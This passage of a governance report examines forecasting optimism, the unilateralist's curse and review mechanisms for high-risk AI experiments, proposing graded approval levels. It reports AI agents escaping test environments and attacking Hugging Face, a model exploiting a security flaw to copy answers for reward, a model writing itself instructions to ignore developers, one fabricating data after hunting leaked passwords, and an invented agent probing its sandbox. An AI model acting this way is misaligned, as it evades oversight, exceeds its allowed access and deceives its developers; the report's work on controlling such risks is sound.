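
Only one in six of the invited investigators replied, and some may have given high figures to sound confident. Their forecasts of success were still somewhat informative. If you picked one successful trial and one unsuccessful trial at random, the investigator of the successful one would have given the higher forecast about three times in four. Even if a team is too confident about all its experiments, a committee can learn something from which ones the team is most confident about.

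It is less clear whether experts outside the team are more realistic. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study of neurology trials in which co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, experts predicted whether other scientists would reproduce five laboratory findings. None were reproduced, yet only 20% of the forecasts about statistical significance favored the correct outcome. However, 137 oncologists who forecast trials in their own specialties were not too optimistic on average. They gave the trials a mean 34% chance of success, and 40% succeeded.

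*Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials* calls the forecasts behind late-stage trials fairly reliable, because new treatments turn out better about as often as worse. This suggests that the profession chooses reasonable treatments to test, but an investigator who is sure that a new treatment will prove better will still be wrong about half the time.

### Whether the optimism extends to danger

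Someone who is too optimistic about a drug's benefits could still be realistic about its side effects. Benjamin and colleagues also asked investigators how likely serious side effects were to exceed a set level, but left out the answers because the reporting of side effects varies too much between trials.

The nearest substitute is *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests* (2017), a review of 48 studies with 13,011 clinicians. Most clinicians underestimated the harm for 20 of 58 outcomes and overestimated it for only 3. For the other 35, most made neither mistake. Clinicians also overestimated benefits more often than they underestimated them. But they were judging ordinary treatments and tests, so we may learn little from the review about how people judge the chance of a disaster in an experiment they have designed themselves.

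The 2023 survey showed that AI researchers don't ignore danger in general. But its questions were about AI as a whole, and a researcher can find AI alarming and still believe that next week's test is safe. There is strong evidence that proposers are optimistic about benefits and schedules, but only suggestive evidence that they underrate danger.

### How the most optimistic team decides for everyone

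Even if nobody is biased, the people who go ahead with an experiment will tend to be those who underrate its danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the **unilateralist's curse**. It arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and they act on their own judgement. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-1800s. A landowner named Thomas Austin did so in 1859, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

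Suppose ten teams could each run the same experiment, and its true value to society is −1, so that nobody should run it. Each team's estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so teams are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. A team goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1. The chance of that is

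1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16,

where Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 is the share of the normal distribution that lies below 1. Nobody goes ahead only if all ten errors are below 1, so the chance that at least one team does is

1 − Φ(1)¹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

Each team makes this mistake 16% of the time, so at least one of the ten teams makes it 82% of the time. With four teams, the chance is about 50%. On average, the most optimistic of the ten teams estimates the experiment's value at about +0.54. A committee that hears only from that team sees a sincere and careful estimate but doesn't learn that most of the other teams decided against the experiment.

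Real teams read the same papers and hire from one another, so they also share some of their errors.

| Share of the error's variance common to all ten teams | At least one team favours the experiment | All ten favour it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 1 in 100 million |
| Half | 54% | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 16% | 16% |

When teams share the same errors, it is less likely that any of them will go ahead with a bad experiment, but their agreement is also much less reassuring. If ten independent teams all favour an experiment, it is almost certainly a good one. But if all ten rely on the same false assumption, their agreement is no better evidence than one team's opinion. AI companies probably share some assumptions about containment, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

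### What it costs to defer to others

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that teams share their evidence and vote if they still disagree. In the example with independent errors, a majority of the ten would favour the experiment only about 0.2% of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide would cut the chance that someone runs the experiment from 82% to 16%, because only one person's error would matter. Teams that can't communicate can set a higher bar for going ahead. In a similar model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that four teams do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate is above about 1. That would lower the chance that any of them runs the bad experiment from 50% to about 9%.

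Deferring to others can, however, block good work. Many advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved of their work, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably never have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, if he had first held a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They add that past scholars were often too deferential for other reasons, so some recklessness may have helped then without helping now.

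Some approval rules block more good experiments than others. If the experiment's true value were +1 instead of −1, a majority of ten independent teams would approve it about 99% of the time. If all ten had to agree, they would approve it only 18% of the time, because a single team could stop it by underestimating its value. Since vetoes block so many good experiments, they make most sense when a bad experiment would do far more harm than a good one would do good.

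When most of a field is wrong about the same thing, a majority can't correct the mistake, and a maverick may be the only person who notices it. That is a good reason to let people publish unpopular ideas, which others can test and reject, but a weak reason to let one team release something that nobody can take back, as Austin did with his rabbits.

AI companies are in a similar position to the ten teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right about its own safeguards. But if each company decides for itself, the one most confident in its safeguards keeps going, and competition then gives the others a reason to follow.

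The same selection can happen among a company's staff. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, recalls an internal discussion about whether the company might ever release a system it had rated as a Critical risk. He and several others argued that the company should commit not to, and it made that commitment. By the time he wrote, many or all of those who had spoken up had left. This is one former employee's account, and people leave jobs for many reasons. But if worried employees tend to resign, the remaining staff will, as a group, be more willing to go ahead, even if nobody has changed their mind.

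### What engineers and managers believed about the shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman points out, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

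The engineers were much closer to the truth. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles with their crews, about one flight in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
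|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's management | 1 in 100,000 |

Technical knowledge alone doesn't explain the order of these estimates, because Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines very well. The independent engineer had the least to lose from a high estimate of the risk and gave the highest one. Four estimates can't prove much, but they fit the idea that people's estimates depend on what they stand to gain.

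Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection so that it would keep funding the agency, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The first problem calls for different incentives, and the second calls for better communication with engineers.

NASA had also gradually relaxed its standards. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case through a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the rings were not meant to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning that the joint didn't work as designed. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, yet officials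 treated each safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable.

### Incentives and risk estimates in AI companies

The same comparison is hard to make for AI companies because the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues checked didn't state how much risk each company accepts. Outsiders therefore have no official figure to compare with the engineers' estimates, but they can examine who makes the decision and what that person stands to gain.

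OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, and its own staff tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. An internal group judged the results. According to the model card, outside experts reviewed the testing method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. Saunders objected to an earlier version of this arrangement, in which a safety group gave advice that the chief executive could overrule. He thinks people who have spent years building something can't be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong. He also recalls that departing employees could lose equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, a policy that OpenAI took steps to undo after it became public.

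The attack on Hugging Face fits Feynman's second explanation better than his first, because what one team observed in May hadn't reached the leaders who handled the incident in July. OpenAI may also have had a more general warning. The Stack, a technology news site, cites a *Financial Times* report that after models escaped their environments in earlier tests, OpenAI heard that its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident".

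In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI explained why nobody was watching the agents closely enough. It had misjudged where the danger lay. It considered internal use of its most advanced models and its main reinforcement learning runs the most dangerous work, so it concentrated its monitoring there and did not monitor every test in which a model used tools.

OpenAI had a financial reason to underrate the danger. It says stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that it won't charge customers for the extra monitoring. Before the attack, a manager who judged the tests safe saved the company that expense, while much of the risk fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face.

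But the agents harmed OpenAI as well. Axios reports that they broke into the company's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI had a strong reason to prevent that, so indifference to strangers can't fully explain its misjudgement.

Some warning signs looked like successes. During one training run, agents learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use didn't work. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but instead it used a security flaw to access the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have seen an improving model, much as NASA's officials saw a series of safe flights.

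### Matching the remedy to the cause

The best remedy for biased judgement is to start from how often similar plans have worked. About 27% of comparable trials finished on time. Someone who forecast a 27% chance for every trial would have scored 0.14 on timing, where lower is better, compared with the investigators' 0.52. An AI developer can likewise count how often containment has failed in earlier tests before considering what is special about the next one.

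Training people to forecast better seems less promising. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 148 cancer specialists to no training or to a short exercise in which they predicted the results of five finished trials and learned how well they had done. When both groups then predicted the results of ongoing trials, the trained group scored 0.21 and the untrained group 0.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

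Review by a committee doesn't guarantee realistic estimates either. Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, studied 50 trials that a Dutch committee had approved. The investigators had overestimated the effect in 40 of them, and the committee's review made the estimate more realistic in only one, by catching a calculation error. The committee had rarely asked investigators to justify the effect they expected. Committees need to ask for that evidence if they want realistic estimates.

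None of this removes the selection effect, because the ten teams in the example have no bias to correct. More accurate estimates would help, since halving the typical error lowers the chance that at least one team goes ahead from 82% to about 21%. But if 100 teams could run the experiment, that chance would rise to 90% even with the smaller error. The teams need to decide jointly, or at least set a higher bar for acting alone.

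A good forecast also achieves little if the decision-maker has a reason to ignore it. NASA's range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, but officials set this record aside. They argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. An organisation with this problem has to give the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from going ahead, and make sure the engineers' own figures reach that person.

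Selection can let a bad experiment through even when the decision-maker has nothing to gain, if the developer can choose who decides. Suppose a company takes its plan to one honest outside reviewer after another until somebody approves it. If the reviewers make independent errors like those of the ten teams, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the first ten will approve a bad experiment. The company should therefore have to tell each reviewer about every earlier refusal.

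## Who should check a high-risk experiment before it starts

An honest outside reviewer can stop a bad experiment only if she sees the right evidence in time and has the power to refuse. Medicine, biology, computing and the AI companies all have checks on risky work, but few of these checks meet all of those conditions.

| Check | What it examines | When it acts | Can it say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
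| Research ethics committee | The plan and the risks to participants | Before the study, then at intervals | Yes |
| Data monitoring board | Results as they come in | During the trial | It advises the sponsor |
| US committee on recombinant DNA | Gene experiments and their containment | Before the riskier experiments | Through the funder |
| US review of dangerous virus research | Proposals that a funding agency refers | Before funding | Through the funder |
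| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Possible harm to society | Before researchers get their grant | It can hold up the money |
| A company's safety group | The company's own tests and safeguards | Mostly before release | Usually it advises leaders |
| Outside assessors | Whatever the company shows them | Mostly before release | Rarely |
| Courts and insurers | Accidents, records and precautions | After harm, or before it if insurance is compulsory | An insurer can refuse cover |

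### Committees that see the plan and boards that see the results

A research ethics committee can refuse a study, but it judges the plan the researchers wrote, and that plan may rest on a mistake. Britain's drug regulator and an ethics committee both approved the TGN1412 trial. Under US rules, a committee weighing a study's risks should also leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. A committee that followed this rule would have to ignore the chance that a published method for removing a model's refusals might help a terrorist.

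A data monitoring board has better information, because it sees a trial's results while the trial is still running. In the 1980s, many American doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which can precede sudden death. A large trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. In April 1989 its board recommended stopping two of them, because 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. The sponsor makes the final decision in such cases, but it would struggle to justify ignoring figures like these.

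Boards set their stopping limits in advance, because frequent checks produce false alarms. If a board checked the results for a useless drug ten times and applied the usual 5% standard each time, it would have about a 19% chance of falsely finding a difference. Boards therefore demand stronger evidence at early checks. A board for AI experiments should tolerate more false alarms, because a needless pause delays the developer by a few days, while a missed escape can hurt strangers. Both the board and the panel that approves a test should see the alerts from every experiment that shares the same containment.

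### What biologists learned from grading their experiments

In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, then set up an advisory committee. NIH's 1976 guidelines banned a few experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one with airlocks. Local committees handled much of the review, so the national committee could concentrate on new or hazardous experiments. As evidence of safety accumulated, NIH moved many experiments to lower containment levels.

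No known epidemic came from this research, but that may be because the organisms were less dangerous than people feared. The grading is still a good model for AI because it reserved the closest scrutiny for the experiments that needed it. However, the guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money.

The committee also depended on what researchers told it. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial that the committee had approved. NIH then asked about similar trials and learned of 691 serious adverse events. The rules required researchers to report such events promptly, but they had done so for only 39.

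Review of dangerous virus research had a similar weakness. From 2017, the US health department reviewed proposals for research that might make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. The reviewers saw only the proposals that the funding agency referred to them, which were just a handful in the first five years. The government planned a broader policy for May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy, a deadline it missed. An AI developer that decides which of its own experiments are dangerous enough to review would have the same discretion as the funding agency had.

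### A condition on grants at Stanford

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers harms to society that ethics committees don't review. Researchers who win a grant from a participating programme don't get the money until they have described how their project might cause such harm and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from several fields then discusses the statement with them and may ask for changes.

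In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals from an AI grant programme. All 26 researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the process again, and 15 (58%) felt it had influenced the design of their project. With so few answers, the true share who felt this influence could plausibly be from 37% to 77%.

These figures show that researchers can tolerate such a review, which answers one common objection. They don't show that it prevented any harm. The projects were also early academic work, with no product launch at stake. The useful part of the design is the timing, because researchers can still change their plans easily before they receive the money.

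### Safety groups inside the companies

An AI company's staff see far more than any outsider, but most of their formal duties concern products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but covers those used internally only "in some cases". For the models it covers, OpenAI writes down why it accepts the remaining risk, drawing on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, and lists foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The company could usefully write such a list for every dangerous test.

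Someone also has to notice when a company's internal rules apply. After the attack on Hugging Face, safety experts interviewed in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought the models involved might already have crossed the threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. If they were right, OpenAI had failed to apply its policy.

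### Who may stop a run and who may restart it

Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams together. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false.

This reverses the burden of proof, since staff no longer have to show that something is wrong before they stop a run. It also tempts them to call doubtful alerts false, particularly if they are researchers whose own work would stop. Someone outside those researchers' teams should therefore recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts.

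The right to stop a run is of little use if the stopping mechanism doesn't work. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) links OpenAI's new Control Room system to an alert that didn't lead to the expected stop. According to OpenAI, Control Room connects all the research jobs in which models produce output, so staff no longer have to find the right switch for each one.

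OpenAI has been less clear about restarts. On 26 August, it promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but did not name those people. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI added that models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before they move from research to employee use, and again before public release. That review applies when a model moves to a new stage, but the July disaster followed a restart within the same stage.

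Anyone on duty should be able to stop a run on their own, because a mistaken stop does little harm, but restarting it should require outside approval, as in the stopping rule for training runs.

### Deadlines for admitting an incident

Reviewers can learn from earlier failures only if they hear about them. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the process that OpenAI introduced in September, in which any employee may flag a suspected incident and the safety and alignment teams put it on one of three tracks.

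| Track | Deadline for public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, generally for complex cases involving third parties |

The track without a fixed deadline would usually cover harm to outsiders, who most need to know. OpenAI can issue an early notice before it finishes investigating, and it should be required to do so in these cases. Legal and security obligations can also delay the details.

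The six incidents OpenAI disclosed with the new process show why deadlines matter. The earliest had happened the previous October, about eleven months before the disclosure. In one case, a model that couldn't find the earnings data it needed searched public code for leaked passwords to online services, tried to use disposable email accounts, and then made the data up. In another, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore messages from its developers, and OpenAI found 27 summaries with such instructions. A committee reviewing a new agent experiment would have wanted to know about both.

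OpenAI employees who think the company should disclose an incident, and are overruled, can appeal to senior leaders. EconoTimes reports that disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. Either way, the company decides what the public hears about its mistakes. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged incidents. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company had disclosed only 28. No court has ruled on this claim. If it is right, a committee that relied on public disclosures would have known about roughly a third of the incidents.

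### Outside assessors and who pays them

On the day California sued it, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). Monitoring during testing is better than reading a report afterwards. But a check tied to a release could miss a model the company never plans to release, like the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face.

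Assessors also need a right to information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigators. If a state government struggles to get answers, an assessor who works by invitation is unlikely to do better.

Who pays the checker also matters, and there is good evidence for this from outside AI. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors kept reporting levels just below the legal limit. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories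 then polluted less.

AI companies could copy this by paying into a common fund that assigns the assessors. Repeating an assessment is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney twice, but a second team could at least rerun some of the tests.

### Attacking a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how a safety case should inform a decision. The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator reads both the case and the review. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The safety case must state a safety objective, the argument that the system meets it, the conditions under which that argument holds, and the supporting evidence.

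Their example of an objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The figure is only an illustration, and it is a hundred times stricter than the limit derived earlier from Britain's rules on industrial accidents. Still, a reviewer can challenge an argument that a system meets a stated number much more easily than an argument that it is "safe enough".

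Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. The independent adviser had supported the work without properly reading the reports.

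The adviser had no reason to look for faults. A developer could instead pay reviewers a fixed fee plus a bonus for each serious fault that a neutral judge confirms. The reviewers would test the developer's assumptions, look for hazards its team had missed, and write the strongest case that the experiment is dangerous. The team would have to answer each point in writing, and the decision-maker would see the whole exchange.

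Two reviewers who work separately can also help estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 12, so her 10 are probably about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of about 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. This estimate is likely to be too low, because both reviewers tend to find the easy faults and may share blind spots.

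Feakins and colleagues want reviewers to look at much more than the finished system. They criticize AI safety cases for mostly arguing that a model is safe because tests at the end of development found nothing wrong. Engineers defend the safety of an aircraft engine by pointing to the decisions that made it safe, from the first design onwards, and tests are only one part of the argument. A safety case that leaves out those decisions can become "paper safety", a document written to approve what the developer has already done.

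The Hugging Face attack supports Feakins and colleagues' argument. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment, so a safety case based on tests would have looked sound. The weakness was in the environment's design, which included a server with a route to the internet. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the next. At OpenAI, training runs and cybersecurity tests shared that server.

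The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because engineers can explain why a turbine blade holds, but nobody can yet explain in the same way why a model won't try to escape. A record of careful decisions therefore supports claims about the containment better than claims about the model's behaviour.

They are also wary of "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, because British defence authorities considered and rejected the method. But the people who devised risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, so that rejection is weak evidence against asking a second team to write one to challenge a safety case.

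### Forecasts that someone can check later

Before an experiment, the team and its reviewers should each write down what they expect to happen and give their forecasts to someone outside the company. Disasters are too rare to test the accuracy of forecasts, so the forecasts should cover more frequent events, such as whether an agent will try to cross a boundary, whether a safeguard will fail, or how many tasks the model will solve.

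Suppose a team estimates that each of 50 tests has a 1% chance of a containment failure, and containment fails in three of them. If the team's estimate were right and the tests were independent, the probability of three or more failures would be only about 1.4%, so the committee should stop relying on that estimate.

The squared-error score from the previous section would barely reveal the problem. Forecasting 1% every time would score 0.059, and forecasting 6%, the actual failure rate, would score 0.056. For rare events, it is better to compare the number of failures a team expected with the number that occurred.

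Reviewers' forecasts should be scored too. If reviewers regularly predict trouble in experiments that go smoothly, the committee should give their warnings somewhat less weight, but it should still consider any specific fault they can demonstrate. A written record also makes it harder for people to believe wrongly afterwards that they had expected the result.

### Liability and insurance

A company that has to pay for the harm its experiments do has a reason to prevent that harm, even if no one reviews its plans. This works well for moderate losses but badly for disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and the company could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $1 billion. Optimistic developers expect to pay hardly anything, as the models of AI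 regulation showed.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose an AI's escape cost its victim $5 million, but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $100 billion. The company would pay an additional $100 million. But a jury would have to decide that probability, which experts can't agree on.

Compulsory insurance can add a check before an experiment starts. American nuclear operators must carry about $500 million of cover for each site and share the cost of larger accidents, up to roughly $16 billion. Their insurer sends engineers to inspect the plants. An insurer for AI experiments could require working monitors and a tested off switch, and could block an experiment by refusing to insure it. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are few from AI experiments. The insurance would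 also cover only what the company could lose, which may be much less than the harm.

### What the law reaches before release

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company can therefore argue that the Act does not cover a dangerous test on its own computers, even if the test goes wrong.

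The opposing argument relies on another part of the same law. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use, and it is hard to see what that duty means if development is exempt. The exemption gives OpenAI only a weak defence for testing one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was newly released when the news broke. OpenAI has a much better case for the other, a research model it never intended to sell. It would be odd if the law restricted a company least when it works with models it considers too dangerous or too experimental to release, but the wording can be read that way. An agent's escape also isn't what most people mean by a real-world test, because nobody planned it.

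California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It doesn't require any developer to get permission for an experiment, but large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as critical if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it.

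The state's lawsuit relies on older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Under these laws, courts can restrict future tests, but only after somebody has been harmed or put in danger.

In a policy paper published in October, OpenAI itself asked for stronger public institutions to carry out evaluations before deployment. But those evaluations would come after the riskiest training and tests.

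### The case against review

Review can harm people by delaying work that would help them. Intensive care units in Michigan cut bloodstream infections by about two thirds by using a short checklist for inserting catheters. The programme was saving lives and the checklist posed little risk to patients, but in late 2007 a US government office decided that the project had needed fuller ethics review. This held up the programme, and the researchers stopped collecting data. The office changed its position a few months later.

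This is a strong objection to reviewing every experiment in the same way, but it applies much less to reviewing the few that could kill strangers. Deadlines would also help. If reviewers of a minor experiment don't answer within, say, three working days, the team should be free to start. A dangerous experiment should wait for explicit approval.

Reviewers may also come to favor the companies they check. Few people understand the most capable models, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or hope to. Assigning reviewers at random and paying them from a common fund would remove some of the pressure, as it did in Gujarat, but it can't change whom they know or where they want to work. The panel should therefore include people from fields such as computer security and accident investigation, whose careers don't depend on AI companies.

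Reviewers may also be too cautious, because the public will blame them if an experiment they approved causes a disaster but will probably never hear about a useful experiment they blocked. As the calculations on the unilateralist's curse showed, giving several parties a veto stops many good experiments. Reviewers who reject an experiment should have to explain why and describe a version they would accept, and someone should check their forecasts against what happens when similar experiments go ahead elsewhere.

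Outside reviewers know less about the model than its developer does, but spotting several of the failures in 2026 required no deep knowledge. A reviewer can ask whether a server connects to the internet, whether anyone has tested the off switch, and who is reading the alerts, and then insist on seeing the answers demonstrated.

### A graded procedure

The procedure below is this report's proposal, and nobody has tried it. The idea of levels comes from the recombinant DNA guidelines. Reviewers set the level by assuming that any one barrier fails and asking what harm to outsiders would then be plausible. They don't have to estimate how likely the failure is.

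| Level | Worst plausible harm if one barrier fails | Who must approve | What the team must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuisance, or losses that money can make good | A manager outside the team | A written plan with limits on what the model can reach |
| 2 | Lasting harm to a few people, or serious damage to an organisation | The company's safety group and an outside assessor, each with a veto | A safety case that one paid reviewer has attacked, recorded forecasts and a tested way to stop |
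| 3 | Deaths, or the failure of an essential service | An outside panel | Everything in level 2, with a second paid reviewer, a monitoring board and insurance |
| 4 | Thousands of deaths or more | A public authority | Everything in level 3, with two independent arguments that the risk is below the ceiling |

At every level, the people who approve an experiment apply the adapted equipoise test and the risk ceiling. They see all earlier refusals and all incidents involving the same containment. Anyone on duty can stop a run, but only those who approved the start can approve a restart.

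A team can lower an experiment's level by at most one by adding a barrier, provided the same flaw couldn't defeat both barriers. This rule gives developers a reason to build better containment instead of arguing about probabilities. Neither the EU nor California has given a public authority the power that level 4 requires, so developers there would have to redesign a level 4 experiment or wait.

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into the software that controls a city's water supply. It plans to give 200 agents a copy of the software, turn off the classifiers that block hacking, and let the agents download tools through an internal server with a route to the internet. The experiment is level 3 because the agents could reach a real water company if that server failed to contain them.

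The team doesn't want to wait for an outside panel, so it copies the tools beforehand and moves the test to computers with no network connection. An agent that breaks out of its software environment would still be confined to those computers. The team asks for level 2.

The paid reviewer visits the room and finds that staff collect the results every evening by plugging in their office laptops, which connect to the internet. The experiment goes back to level 3 until the team replaces the laptops with a device that can only send data out of the test computers to a separate, offline machine. The outside assessor also asks whether the test would benefit people who drink the water. The developer agrees to report any flaws to the software's maker before publishing anything, and to start with five agents instead of 200. With those changes, the assessor and the safety group approve.

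The team forecasts a 1% chance that an agent will try to leave its environment in the first week. The assessor forecasts 20%. On the third day, an agent stops working on the water software and starts probing the computer it runs on. It finds no way out, and a monitor alerts the engineer on duty, who stops the run.

The team wants to restart the same afternoon, since the containment held. The assessor refuses until the team can explain why the agent gave up on its task. The copied software turns out to have lacked a file, which made the task impossible. The team repairs it, tells the agents that they may report a broken task, and tests the off switch again. The assessor and the safety group then approve another week with five agents, but they won't yet consider 200, because the team's forecast was much further off than the assessor's.
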